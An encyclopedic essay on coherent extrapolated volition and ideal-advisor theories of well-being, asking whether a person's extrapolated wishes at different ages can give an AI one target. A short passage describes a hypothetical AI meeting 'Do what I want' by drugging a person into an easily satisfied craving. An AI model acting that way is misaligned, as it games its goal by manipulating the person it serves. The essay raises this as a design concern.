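# Does a person have one extrapolated volition? Change over time and the target of AI alignment

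## Extrapolated volition and ideal advisors

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal about what a very powerful artificial intelligence should aim at. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky set it out in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which he wrote for the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He suggested that such a system should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought better and had become more like the people they wish to be. He thought this safer than having it obey people's literal requests, which often rest on mistakes, or a moral code from its programmers, who also make mistakes. The idea belongs to AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, but philosophers have discussed a related view since the nineteenth century, that a person's good is whatever a better-informed version of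 that person would want.

A person's extrapolated volition may differ with age. Someone may prize adventure at 25 and quiet and family at 65, and even with all the facts and unlimited time to think, the person at each age may still want different things. Yet writers in both fields tend to speak of "what a person would want" as though there were one answer. The philosopher David Sobel raised this objection to the philosophical theories in 1994, and it also applies to the AI proposal. How serious it is depends on what one extrapolates, from what starting point, and for what purpose.

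### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks a friend to hand it to him, but the friend knows that the diamond is in box B. Handing over box A would comply with Fred's request but hardly help him. Yudkowsky uses the word *volition* for the sense in which Fred wants box B, even though his *decision* is for box A.

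Yudkowsky gives four descriptions of what goes wrong if Fred gets box A: Fred will be disappointed, he will later wish he had chosen differently, he wanted the box with the diamond all along, and he would have chosen B had he known the diamond was there. All four are true in this case, but in other cases some can be true when others are false. For example, a choice may dull a person so much that they never regret it. CEV builds mainly on the fourth, counterfactual description, although Yudkowsky often appeals to predictable regret as well.

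Knowing Fred's volition does not settle how to help him. The friend could tell him the truth, open both boxes, hand over B, quietly move the diamond into A, or let him make his mistake so that he chooses more carefully next time. Between humans, Yudkowsky recommends extrapolating no further than the other person would readily agree with, since people are bad at this sort of extrapolation and too fond of meddling. He thinks different precautions apply to a machine with a genie's powers. If the machine warned Fred that his wish was dangerous, then granted it because Fred indignantly ordered it to, Yudkowsky would see little moral difference from shooting him.

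Now suppose Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and the question is what the code of a beneficial AI should look like. To answer it, Fred would need years of education, new skills, and answers to moral questions he does not yet know how to ask. Yudkowsky concedes that Freds whose lives branched differently over those years would probably write different AIs, and he wonders whether today's Fred would recognise any of them. Some of Fred's wishes do not depend on this education. For example, he would not want anyone to turn the solar system into paperclips, even though he does not know what a paperclip is. So even when extrapolation starts from one person at one moment, some questions have easy answers and others may have several.

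A person's *extrapolated volition* is what they would want after a specified process of learning, reasoning and self-improvement that starts from their actual mind. Yudkowsky calls the process a *dynamic*. In his example, it takes a description of Fred's mind, perhaps a full readout of his brain, along with whatever else the AI knows, and outputs a conclusion about what Fred would want. Yudkowsky leaves the steps in between open, calling them "something complicated". He points out that the name does not guarantee that the process finds what Fred would want, since one could replace Fred with a potted plant, decode the waving of its leaves, and call that an extrapolation too.

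### The formula

The 2004 formula narrows down which processes count. Under it, the AI should do what humanity would wish if people knew more, thought faster and better, were closer to the people they want to be, and had matured further together. It should act where this extrapolation settles on an answer and where different people's wishes support each other. It should extrapolate these wishes and interpret the result in ways people would themselves endorse.

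In the case of the boxes, Fred needs to know more. Thinking faster covers a person who, given another week, would have found a much simpler way to get what they wanted. The clause about the people we wish we were goes further, because it changes motives as well as information. Yudkowsky imagines that Fred has decided to kill a man called Steve. Fred tells himself that Steve hurts others and someone must stop him, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow it. If a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, Yudkowsky does not count the killing as part of Fred's volition.

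Arbital's later restatement, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, extrapolates a single person's volition in three directions: more knowledge, more consideration of arguments, and more reflectivity, meaning self-knowledge and to some degree self-control. The restatement acknowledges that reflectivity raises an awkward question about which parts of a self should control which others. The question becomes more awkward when a person changes with age. More facts might well bring the younger and older selves closer together, but if each also moves towards the person it wishes to be, and their ideals differ, the same procedure could move them further apart.

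Yudkowsky offered three rough measures of an extrapolation, which he expected to replace with something more principled. *Spread* is the degree to which the extrapolation has several possible results. If there is a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can predict, your volition about the banana has spread. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when you would refuse the banana if you got it and complain if you did not. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to your present self. At short distance, you would agree as soon as you heard the explanation, as Fred would about box B. At medium distance, you would need long education and argument before the result looked obvious. Yudkowsky puts Fred's change of heart about Steve in this category. At long distance, you would find the result incomprehensible.

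The wish to be a better person can reduce or increase spread. In Yudkowsky's example, someone torn between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if they were nicer. Someone unsure what kind of person to become carries that uncertainty into many other choices. The 25-year-old and the 65-year-old present a somewhat different problem. An extrapolation from each age could yield one definite answer, with no spread or muddle, and the two answers could still conflict.

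### A process to run once

Yudkowsky proposed CEV as an *initial dynamic* rather than a permanent constitution. The AI would run it once to find out what system people would want in its place. The answer might be an improved method of extrapolation, a legislature, a different kind of machine, or nothing, in which case the AI should shut itself down in an orderly way. He distinguished CEV's role as an initial dynamic from the question of whether a world under CEV would be a "Nice Place to Live", and admitted that he had conflated the two while drafting. The distinction is meant to reduce what the programmers have to get right. They need a starting process good enough to find a better one, and they should avoid building in rules that later rounds could not remove.

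Tarleton (2010), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, similarly described the aim as a system for discovering which goals people would, on reflection, want such agents to have. This is a demanding target, and in his restatement on Arbital, Yudkowsky rules it out for anyone's first attempt at an advanced AI and recommends starting with a system for limited tasks.

Yudkowsky would base the process on the billions of people alive when it runs. Because it runs only once, each of them would enter it at whatever age they had reached by then.

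He considered and rejected an AI that gives each individual their own wish. Humanity could start with a collective process and move to an individual one if people turned out to want that, but he saw no way to move back, since separate individual volitions could not redesign the rules that govern how they interact. Any mistake in those rules would be permanent. He also worried about infants, whose minds at six months contain no plan to become adults. An AI that extrapolated only what is in an infant's mind might turn the infant into something no parent would recognise.

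This argument concerns who gets to decide. The calculation still uses individual volitions, because Yudkowsky defines coherence as strong agreement between many extrapolated individual volitions that are free of muddle and spread where they agree. Before an AI can measure agreement between people, it seems to need to know what each of them would want, or their *personal CEV*. One variant of the proposal finishes each person's extrapolation separately, then lets the extrapolated people negotiate.

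The dependence may be looser than that. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to model people growing up together, and thought it wrong to extrapolate someone as if they made every decision alone. The AI can also identify some wishes without a complete model of the person. Nearly everybody, at nearly any age, would want not to be turned into paperclips, and the AI can establish this without knowing details such as which pizza toppings they would settle on. It would have to know which version of a person to consult only where their considered wishes change over a lifetime.

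### The philosophers' ideal advisor

The philosophical precursor of personal CEV was an attempt to fix the idea that what is good for a person is what they desire. In *Methods of Ethics*, Henry Sidgwick objected that people desire champagne they know will disagree with them, and that things they longed for can disappoint them once they have them. He proposed that the desirable is what a person would desire given a perfect forecast, "emotional as well as intellectual", of what having it would be like.

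That account still had a problem, because some ways of living change people's desires for the worse, and a man may live out his days as "a contented pig" without ever regretting it. Sidgwick therefore defined a man's future good on the whole as what he would *now* desire if he accurately foresaw, and fully imagined in the present, the consequences of every course open to him. Under this definition, the man's later contentment can't justify his decline, but his later selves are all judged by his present desires, even though some of those selves may have changed for the better. Sidgwick thought the definition intelligible but too elaborate to be what people ordinarily mean by their good, and he found it closer to common sense to include a dictate of reason in the notion.

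Twentieth-century philosophers developed the idea in several forms. John Rawls identified a person's good with the plan of life they would choose after careful reflection on all the relevant facts, including what it would be like to carry the plan out. Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to relevant information, which he called "cognitive psychotherapy". The economist John Harsanyi appealed to the preferences a person would have if they knew all the facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care, and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, traces these views back to John Stuart Mill's test of asking people who know both of two options which they prefer. Sobel shows the idea's appeal with the example of someone who has never tasted pineapple and has no desire for it, but would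 love it and benefit from it. By the end of the century, Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, described a consensus among those who base well-being on desire that actual desires are not the ones that count.

*Ideal advisor theories* hold that what is good for a person is what a fully informed, fully rational version of them would want for their actual self. This can differ from what the informed version would want for itself. Suppose someone would like to go to the cinema but does not know when the film starts. Looking up the times would be good for her, but her fully informed counterpart already knows them and has no wish to look them up. The theories therefore appeal to what the counterpart would want for her, given her situation and what she does not know.

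Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, gave the best-known account of an ideal advisor. The advisor, A+, is the actual person, A, with complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings and faultless reasoning about means and ends. What is good for A is what A+ would want A to want, or more generally to seek, if he were in A's actual condition. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill abroad and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie cannot tell that he is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this, and also knows how unappealing Lonnie finds clear liquids, but would still want Lonnie to want them, so on this account clear liquids are good for Lonnie and milk is not.

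In a footnote, Railton made the definition more exact by adding a time. Something is good for A *at time t* if it satisfies an interest of A's whose basis, in facts about A and his circumstances, exists at t. This definition allows for a person who changes, but Railton added that he could not go into the issues raised by the way interests evolve over time.

Philosophers still dispute whether advice from a fully informed version of a person has any authority over that person. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, imagines David, who has no feeling for music and is staying near a music festival. A fully informed David might have become a music lover and want the actual David to go. Zhuang doubts that this gives the actual David a reason to spend an evening on something he will not enjoy. Railton can partly answer this objection, since his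 ideal advisor must consider the actual person's condition and could take David's likely boredom into account. But the more the advisor differs from the person, the less clear it is why the person should follow the advice.

### From a theory of the good to a method for an AI

The literatures on extrapolated volition and ideal advisors came together around 2012, when Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) recommended "ideal preference theories" of value in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* as a promising basis for the ethics of very powerful machines. A year later, Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson compared personal CEV directly with ideal advisor theories and drew two distinctions that matter for the problem of change.

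Idealising a person differs from extrapolating them. To idealise is to specify a version of someone by its qualities, such as perfect logic or unlimited speed of thought, without saying how they would acquire them. To extrapolate is to work out what someone would become through certain changes or experiences, and the result may be far from perfect. CEV extrapolates, and so do some ideal advisor theories. Both procedures yield an *ideal self*, in a loose sense. But an extrapolation has to start from a person's mind as it is at some moment, so whoever carries it out must choose that moment.

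Muehlhauser and Williamson also separated defining a person's good from estimating it. Ideal advisor theorists usually aim to define a person's good, so their accounts must give a plausible answer in every case. Personal CEV is meant only to help an AI find out, accurately enough, what is of value to someone. Yielding two incompatible answers is a problem for a definition, but it may mean only that a method of estimation is imprecise, and engineers can tolerate some imprecision.

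How reassuring this is depends on what is being estimated. Sobel recounts a challenge from the philosopher David Enoch, who asked why anyone who grounds a person's good in their desires should idealise those desires. Enoch's analogy was charging a watch's battery, which makes the reading more reliable because the time does not depend on the watch. If the reading determined the time, a better battery could not make it more accurate. Sobel answers that information gives people a truer idea of what they are choosing between, much as cleansing the palate between ice creams helps a taster compare them, and that this is reason enough to idealise even without an independent fact for the tasting to get right.

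The analogy also bears on personal CEV. If a person's good is a fact independent of their ideal selves, then a conflict between the self extrapolated from age 25 and the self extrapolated from age 65 is like a disagreement between two watches, and at least one of them is wrong. Without such a fact, it is hard to see what either self could be wrong about. Yudkowsky's position does not supply this independent fact. On Arbital he presents CEV as a target for an AI alongside a theory of what "right" means, which identifies rightness with the extrapolated volition of a given person speaking at a given time.

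## The objection: a changing person has many ideal selves

Railton's footnote and Yudkowsky's account of what "right" means both tie a person's good to a particular time. But people also want to know what would be good for them over a whole life. To tell them, an ideal advisor theory has to combine the advice given at each time into advice for one person. Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that no obvious way of doing this works. This was the first of his four objections to defining well-being by fully informed preferences, which he concluded was unworkable. Consequentialists tend to judge how good each person's life is and then add up the judgments. Critics had mostly attacked the adding, but Sobel thought the judging was at least as doubtful.

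Muehlhauser and Williamson summarise this objection, which they call "too many voices". In numbered steps, their summary runs roughly as follows:

1. What is good for a person is what a fully informed, fully rational version of them would want for them.
2. This ideal self judges options from the evaluative perspective of the person it comes from, meaning that person's sense of what matters and how much.
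3. People's evaluative perspectives change over their lives.
4. So each person has a set of ideal selves, one for each time.
5. Some of these ideal selves may give conflicting advice.
6. Ideal advisor theories contain no rule for choosing between them.
7. So where the advice conflicts, these theories do not settle what is good for the person.

One could reply that a changing person need not have changing ideal selves. People might change their minds all their lives and still have ideal selves who agree, if full information always led them to the same view. Sobel's objection works only if some of a person's perspective survives the idealisation.

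Campbell (2006), in *Phenomenal Well-Being*, gives the example of Jackie, who thinks she is happily married. She sees a film about a woman whose husband has for years had an affair with her sister, and judges the woman's life very pitiable. Jackie then comes home to find that her own husband and sister have done the same. Campbell thinks she might now judge that her own life is not pitiable, because it contains friendships and projects that she had undervalued. The two lives are alike in the relevant ways, and she knows the painful fact about each when she judges it. Perhaps her first judgment was cold, or perhaps the second is a defence mechanism. Campbell finds it hard to say which is more authentic, and more facts about the affair would not obviously help.

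The objection is only that a person's ideal selves *may* conflict. Even a possible conflict is a problem for a definition, which has to cover every possible person. Someone building an AI has more reason to care how often real people's ideal selves would conflict, and about what.

Sobel's other objections concern a single ideal self. If some lives can be judged only by someone who has lived them, the advisor would have to live each in turn, with its memory wiped in between. Sobel doubts that it could judge the lives fairly, or stay sane, once all the memories came back. He also worries that an advisor used to its superior condition might think the actual person better off dead, much as we might think we would be better off dead after a severe brain injury.

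### From the ideal advisor to personal CEV

Muehlhauser and Williamson apply the objection to AI. They argue that CEV probably depends at least partly on personal CEVs, and that a personal CEV closely resembles the wishes of an ideal advisor, so objections to one may also apply to the other. The result of the extrapolation is also likely to vary with when it starts. The AI therefore needs some way to reach an overall account of what the person would want, a problem they consider as serious for personal CEV as for the philosophical theories.

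Yudkowsky replied that CEV had allowed for this since 2004, because it was meant to consider a range of possible results. In his view, only the available hardware limits how many selves the AI should model. Modelling more selves would give the AI a fuller picture of how they disagree, but it would still need a rule for deciding what to do about the disagreement. For this, Yudkowsky pointed to a parliament of selves, an idea he took from the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

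Let E(t) be the output of extrapolating a person's state at time t, so that E(25) is what they would want if the process started from their mind at 25. The *single-account claim* is that E(t) is the same, or near enough, for all relevant t. "Near enough" means that any differences would not change what the AI should do, and "relevant" allows us to exclude some times, such as infancy.

A difference between E(25) and E(65) counts against this claim only if the two rank the same options differently. If E(25) includes going dancing this evening and E(65) includes an evening at home forty years later, they don't conflict, because an AI could arrange both.

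### Ignorance, tastes and ideals

Some differences between a person's younger and older selves come from ignorance. At 25 someone may refuse to save for old age because she thinks old people want very little, but by 65 she knows better. Extrapolation removes this difference, since it gives both selves the facts.

Other differences are matters of taste. She likes loud concerts at 25 and silence at 65, and neither preference is a mistake. An AI can serve each taste while she has it, and both ideal selves could approve of this plan. The two tastes can still compete for resources, since money spent on concerts can't go toward a house in the country, and loud enough concerts could damage the hearing she later needs to enjoy birdsong. But neither self has to think the other's tastes are unworthy of attention.

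This assumes that each ideal self cares about what the person will enjoy at other ages. Derek Parfit doubted that a subjectivist, who thinks people's reasons come from their own attitudes, could guarantee such concern. He imagined someone who knows he will be in agony later but has no present desire to avoid it, even after ideal deliberation. If only present desires give reasons, this person has no reason to prevent the agony.

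Sobel (2011), in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, answered with his Reasons Transfer Principle: if someone will later have a reason to get something, they have a reason now to help bring it about. He regards this as a rule of sound deliberation, like the rule that preferences should be transitive (someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C). It does not determine what anyone should care about in the first place.

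For an AI, then, tastes are harmless only if the extrapolation includes such a rule. Yudkowsky's formula has people know more, think faster and be more the people they wish to be, but it leaves open whether they would follow this rule. Without it, E(25) could be indifferent to agony at 65.

The principle does not require people to serve every desire they have ever had. Sobel discusses a child who wants to drive a fire truck at 50 but has long since lost interest by that age. Intuitively, the childhood wish gives the adult no reason to drive one. Sobel suggests that perhaps only *now-for-now* desires, which are desires for something at the time one has the desire, are an ultimate source of reasons. The child's wish was a now-for-then desire. A taste for silence at 65 is a now-for-now desire, so on this view the 25-year-old has a reason to provide for it.

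An ideal is a view about what is worth wanting or what sort of person to be. Ideals are harder to deal with because people apply them to years in which they may no longer hold them. Suppose a woman thinks at 25 that a comfortable old age would betray everything she stands for. She does not want an AI to make her comfortable at 65 just because she will like it by then. At 65 she thinks her younger self's standards were mostly vanity. The AI cannot satisfy both ideals by following each one at the age she holds it, because each is about her whole life.

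Sobel describes a starker case in which someone who is not vicious knows that they will become vicious and will then strongly want to torture people. This future desire may well not move them now. Sobel calls such cases difficult and sets them aside, admitting in a footnote that they need more discussion before anyone can feel fully comfortable with the Reasons Transfer Principle. The too-many-voices objection is also strongest in these cases.

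Ideals can also depend on ignorance. If a person despises comfort because she mistakenly thinks it makes people dull, she may give up that ideal once her belief is corrected. So we cannot infer how much her ideal selves would conflict just from how much her actual selves do. Only the conflict that remains after correction matters, and for most people nobody knows how much would remain.

Suppose that some disagreement among a person's ideal selves survives. An AI can bring about one of three futures. In X she spends her life exploring, at some risk; in Y she devotes it to a demanding public cause; and in Z she lives quietly among family and friends. Each future already suits her tastes at each age as well as it can, and her ideal selves know all the relevant facts. The invented scores below run from 0 for a self's least favourite future to 10 for its favourite.

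| Ideal self from age | X: exploration | Y: public cause | Z: family and quiet |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 25 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| 45 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 65 | 4 | 0 | 10 |

Each self has a definite view, but each favours a different future, so the single-account claim is false for this person. Whichever future the AI chooses, one of the selves ranks it last.

The numbers in different rows may not mean the same thing. A 10 at 25 might express a passionate preference and a 10 at 65 a mild one. Economists and philosophers have long argued about how to compare the strength of different people's preferences. *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati 1995) notes that the philosopher Allan Gibbard defends a nineteenth-century view that the problem arises just as much within one person. If he is right, the three rows are no easier to compare just because they all belong to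 one woman.

### An estimate of what?

Muehlhauser and Williamson took comfort in personal CEV being only a method of estimation. This helps if the ideal selves differ slightly or the AI's model of the person is a bit off, but it helps little with the three futures. Even with all nine scores exactly right, an AI could not determine which future to choose, because nobody has said what it is supposed to measure.

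Extrapolation might be measuring a fact about what is good for the woman that does not depend on what any of her ideal selves want. The AI would then need to know which selves are better judges of that fact, and it cannot test this by extrapolation alone.

The AI might instead be estimating what she would want if her volition were extrapolated from one particular time, such as the day the AI runs. If she is 25 that day, X is the right answer by definition, and her other selves are at most evidence about it. If the AI is estimating some combination of all three rows, someone has to specify the combination before an estimate of it can be accurate or inaccurate. Either way, the objection becomes a question about why the designers chose that target.

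Muehlhauser and Williamson also had a more modest purpose in mind for CEV, as an initial dynamic that only has to choose its own successor. The AI may not need to rank X, Y and Z to do this. Three selves who disagree about them might all accept a successor that keeps the options open and leaves the choice to the woman herself, though they might not.

For example, her self at 25 might want a system that holds her to her ideals and refuse one that lets her gradually give them up for comfort. The estimating role therefore helps most where the selves disagree about how to live but agree about who or what should decide, and that agreement would need checking.

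### Can one advisor appreciate every life?

Each self in the table can score all three futures. Rosati doubts that an ideal advisor could do even that. Norlin (1995), who reviewed her paper, divides her case into two arguments.

One argument is that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Suppose someone hurts her friends by freely pointing out their faults. To understand this hurt fully, her ideal advisor must empathise with the friends. But if she has no empathy herself, she may not care what such an advisor wants for her. Similarly, Norlin says, someone who hates chocolate need not order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed version of them wants it.

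Her deeper argument is that the idea of such an advisor is incoherent. A person can easily choose between liquorice and peach ice cream, because eating one does not change their tastes. But choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness means cultivating certain sensibilities or suppressing them. A normal person must already be a certain sort of person to appreciate either life fully. An advisor who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that it had no personality of its own from which to prefer one. Murphy quotes a similar thought from Sobel's 1994 paper, that the limitations full information removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

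If Rosati is right, perhaps neither E(25) nor E(65) exists in the form the theory needs, which is a problem even before anyone compares them. E(25) gives Z a score of 0, but this could mean either that she understands a quiet family life and rejects it or that she cannot appreciate it.

Norlin objects that Rosati shows only that trying to imagine such an advisor leads to vexing problems, not that one is impossible. He also points out that her arguments apply only to *full* information, meaning everything there is to know about one's options. They might not apply to an account that gave a person all the information she could take in. Rosati herself speaks of "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. This is closer to CEV, which asks what people would want if they knew more.

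This escape makes agreement between the ideal selves less likely, because what a person can take in depends on who they are at the time. A 25-year-old who has never cared for a child or a dying parent may be unable to grasp some of what the 65-year-old knows. If the extrapolation respects such limits, E(25) and E(65) have different information, and even differences due to ignorance can remain. Removing the limits brings back the problem of Rosati's chameleon.

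Campbell accepts a less demanding advisor. He proposes comparing lives two at a time, with a points system to handle ties and circular rankings, and he thinks the ranking should be accurate but need not be perfectly precise. People can choose between ice cream flavours even though they have trouble comparing them exactly. His model suits its subject, which is how satisfying a life is from the inside. It is less clear that it would help with Rosati's choice, where the person's way of judging changes with the life they choose. Campbell hopes idealised judges would eventually converge, but he also says that Railton's theory allows them to diverge, and that full information might never lead an addict to appreciate having been forced to quit.

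Anton Tupa, in a doctoral thesis of the same year, questions whether the advisor needs to experience each life. He thinks it could judge a life from the facts about it, and doubts that knowing what something is *like* matters much to evaluating it. If so, one advisor could assess both the sympathetic life and the obtuse one without becoming either person. Yudkowsky makes a related point about heroin. An addicted version of himself would think heroin an excellent idea, but he would not want an AI to count the strength of that craving as a reason to give him any. He would rather it modeled how his current values judge future experiences.

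This reply avoids the chameleon problem, but it fits poorly with a main reason for idealising desires. Sobel defends idealisation on the ground that it gives people a truer idea of what their options would be like, such as the taste of a pineapple they have never tried. An advisor who knew the chemistry of pineapple but not its taste would not be much help. And if the person's current values are the standard for judging, the reply does not resolve the conflict between the person at 25 and at 65, because those values also belong to a particular time.

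Rosati also worries that full-information accounts identify people with their present motives and so cannot help them decide what kind of person to be. Beaulieu (1997) replies in *The Normative Authority of Our Fully Informed Judgments* that a person's ideals are part of what motivates them, so the account can include those ideals. This seems right, but it also means that the extrapolation includes whatever ideals the person holds at the starting time.

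Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, largely agrees with Sobel but puts more weight on practical obstacles. A person might need several lifetimes to learn enough, and what seems good may change as new information arrives. Limiting the information to the science of the person's own day would make their good depend, implausibly, on when they happened to live. The amount of learning might not be an obstacle for a powerful enough AI. But Loeb also traces the appeal of these theories to two intuitions, one about motivation and one about knowledge. These conflict for personal CEV, because starting from the person's actual mind keeps the result close to what moves them, while adding knowledge can take it further away.

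### Sobel's later defence of subjectivism

Sobel later defended the kind of theory he had criticised. In his 2016 book *From Valuing to Value*, he argues that things are good for people because people value them, and that informed attitudes are the ones that count. King (2019), reviewing the book, found it frustrating that Sobel defends full information late in the book after giving such a bleak verdict on it early on. Sobel is open about his doubts, and Asarnow, another reviewer, quotes him as "not at all confident that subjective accounts are correct".

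According to Bramble, who also reviewed the book, Sobel suggests two ways round the problem of fitting every possible life into one mind in a postscript to the 1994 paper. An advisor might compare possible futures in pairs, without comparing every option with every other. Or one might ask only how far a person's preferences are satisfied within each life, without comparing lives. A life in which 74 percent of them are satisfied would then be good for the person to that degree. Sobel calls theories of this second kind *isolatable*.

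Bramble remains as pessimistic as Sobel was in 1994 about building a detailed ranking from pairwise comparisons. He also doubts that people's preferences about their actual lives carry much authority if they know little about the lives they might have led. Another difficulty for isolatable theories is that someone whose desires have shrunk to fit their circumstances could score very well.

Sobel's later view is that a person's reasons depend on their informed concerns at all times, and that present concerns have no special authority. The philosopher Thomas Nagel had suggested that if we count a person's concerns over time and not just their present ones, there might be no good ground for leaving out everyone else's. Sobel replies that a person is a single creature extended in time, so their later concerns are as much theirs as their present ones, while other people's concerns are not. Subjectivists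 still disagree about this. In *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or the Guise of Caring*, Shemmer (2020) sides with those who think that only current desires are fundamental sources of reasons, against those who include future ones.

Sobel's view gives all three rows of the table some standing, but it offers no way to choose between X, Y and Z. His suggestion about now-for-now desires would narrow the conflict by removing the 25-year-old's authority over how she lives at 65. But it would treat her ideals much like tastes, and someone who has made a lifelong commitment may not accept that the commitment ends when the feeling does.

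He also leaves open what to do about future selves who may never exist. He admits that the Reasons Transfer Principle does not say how the possibility that someone will develop a desire to paint affects their reasons now. The problem is harder for an AI, since its own actions could affect whether the person takes up painting. By influencing the person's life, it could partly choose which 65-year-old it would later have to consult.

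There are four main ways to respond to the three selves. One can extrapolate from a single moment, though Muehlhauser and Williamson thought that any choice of moment would look ad hoc. One can combine the selves, for instance in a parliament, which requires some way to weigh one self's losses against another's gains. One can argue that a real person's ideal selves would agree; Sobel examined a similar claim about all rational agents in 1999. Or one can accept that she has no single extrapolated volition, and ask what an AI could do for her without one.

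## First answer: take the extrapolation from one moment

The simplest way to deal with ideal selves who disagree is to listen to only one of them. If an AI extrapolates the woman in the table only from her mind at 25, it should choose X, the life of exploration, and has no conflict to resolve. The designers still have to decide which moment counts. They could choose the prime of life or the last lucid day before death, when a person has seen the most, but the usual choice is the present.

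One practical reason is that the AI can examine only her present mind. Her mind at ten is gone, and her mind at 65 will depend on what happens to her in between, including what the AI does. Yudkowsky wrote that the extrapolation has to climb "from the foothills of your current self", and Arbital's later formula is based on what currently existing humans would want. Another reason is that when a person asks what would be good for her, she asks with the concerns she has at that time. At 25 she can give weight to what she will want at 65, but she decides how much weight according to her concerns at 25.

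### "Right" as a fixed constant

Yudkowsky's theory of what "right" means gives another reason to extrapolate from one moment. Arbital's page on the theory, now hosted on LessWrong, compares rightness with the number of apples on a table. We get the number by applying a logical function, counting, to a physical scene, and we get rightness by applying a far more complicated function to a possible state of the world. This function starts from everything the person now values. It also includes the arguments that might change their mind and their standards for telling a valid argument from something that merely changes minds, such as a spiralling pattern of pixels that hacks the brain.

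For a given person at a given moment, "right" refers to a *logical constant*, the result of extrapolating that person from that moment. Like the thousandth digit of pi, it has a definite value even for someone who has never computed it. People cannot run the extrapolation on themselves, so they remain uncertain about what is right, but they can get evidence. If a trustworthy and very intelligent AI told you that you wouldn't want to eat cows after thinking for a while, that would be evidence about whether eating cows is right.

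If "right" meant whatever your extrapolated volition favoured at the time, taking a pill that made you want to kill people would make killing right. The theory avoids this by tying the constant to your actual mind and keeping it fixed when you imagine having a different one. When you ask today whether killing would be right after the pill, you are asking about E(today), so killing would still be wrong even though you would then want to do it.

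A fixed constant also matters for building an AI. In *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008), Yudkowsky tried to clarify his view after the philosopher Toby Ord summarised it as "I should X" means that I would attempt X if I were fully informed. He imagined an AI built on the principle "Do what I want". If "what I want" covers anything the person comes to want, the AI could satisfy the principle by changing the person. It could give the woman a drug that makes her crave something easy to supply, and then supply plenty of it. An AI that aims at E(25) gains nothing from the drug, because a new craving at 26 does not alter what counts as success. This is probably the best argument for fixing a starting time, although anyone who could influence her the week before that time would still have a reason to do so.

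The theory is less helpful for deciding which of her selves an AI should serve. At 65 she also speaks at a particular moment, so by "right" she means E(65). At either age, she can truly say that her self at the other age wants something other than what is right. Strictly, the two selves don't disagree, because each uses "right" for a different constant. The theory explains what she is asking about at each age, but it gives a designer no reason to prefer one age to the other.

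Forty years of living also differ from a pill, because some of what changes her in those years may be arguments and experiences that she would have accepted at 25 as good reasons to change. E(25) already includes their effects. But whether a reason is good depends on the standard she holds at 25. If she believes then that comfort corrupts people much as a drug would, growing old may, by the standard of E(25), change her in the same way as the pill, only more slowly.

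### Can the actual person choose her ideal self?

Even if we extrapolate from a single moment, a person may have more than one ideal self. Greenie, an invented example from philosophy, values health, friendship and intellectual stimulation, and very strongly wants to protect the environment. With full information and perfect reasoning, she might become a conservationist, a marine biologist, a climate scientist or a banker who invests in green technology. She might also become an eco-terrorist who finds the work meaningful and enjoys the company of other eco-terrorists. If Greenie's good depends only on her own desires, we can't use an outside standard to rule out the eco-terrorist. The conservationist and the eco-terrorist may find each other repulsive, even though both are extrapolated from Greenie at the same moment.

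One could give authority to the ideal self most like the actual Greenie. But it is unclear whether to measure likeness by how many of her desires a self keeps, how strong those desires are, or how long she has had them. And we idealise her because her present desires contain mistakes, so it is odd to favour a self for staying close to them.

A more promising solution borrows the idea of trusteeship from politics. A representative who acts as a trustee uses her own judgment about her constituents' interests rather than simply following their instructions. On this proposal, Greenie would choose one of her ideal selves to entrust with her life if she could survey them all, and she should do what that self would want her to do. An objector may ask why a confused and ill-informed person should choose among her betters. The reply is that every candidate is already informed and coherent, so none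 of the options is irrational. Greenie need not pick the most familiar candidate. She might look at the eco-terrorist and feel that this is what she has been looking for all along, and some people will find that possibility worrying.

The proposal lets Greenie choose again, at each point in her life, which ideal self to trust. She could entrust herself to the banker this year and begin to live like the marine biologist next year without being irrational. By then her ideal selves are versions of a new actual self who has committed to banking and invested in it. If one of them still recommends marine biology after considering what she would lose by switching, she may follow that advice. This seems sensible for a person running her own life. But an AI that consulted her once and then acted for fifty years would let her choose in the first year and not in the second, even though the same argument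 supports letting her choose in both.

Greenie also needs a definite preference among the candidates, and she may not have one. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) examines the view that what is valuable for a person is what they would value after some idealising procedure, and asks what determines which procedure counts. The person's actual attitudes could determine it, but people are often torn about how to make up their minds. The procedure that someone called Bob would set up might depend on the weather, what he had for breakfast, or the order in which he had read certain books. If we ask Bob which of these situations represents him best, his answer may depend on the same things.

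Carlsmith also asks why attitudes about procedure should overrule other attitudes. Suppose Harriet has a sadistic desire for her co-worker to suffer, and wishes she didn't have it. Many idealisers would remove the desire and keep the wish, but both are just desires, and it is not obvious why a desire about another desire should take priority. Giving priority to attitudes about procedure also risks treating people's present views about procedure as infallible. Someone might endorse a procedure that locks in their beliefs early and excludes the facts that would overturn them. Even a careful person may reasonably doubt her favourite method of reflection if she learns that it would make her give up something she cherishes.

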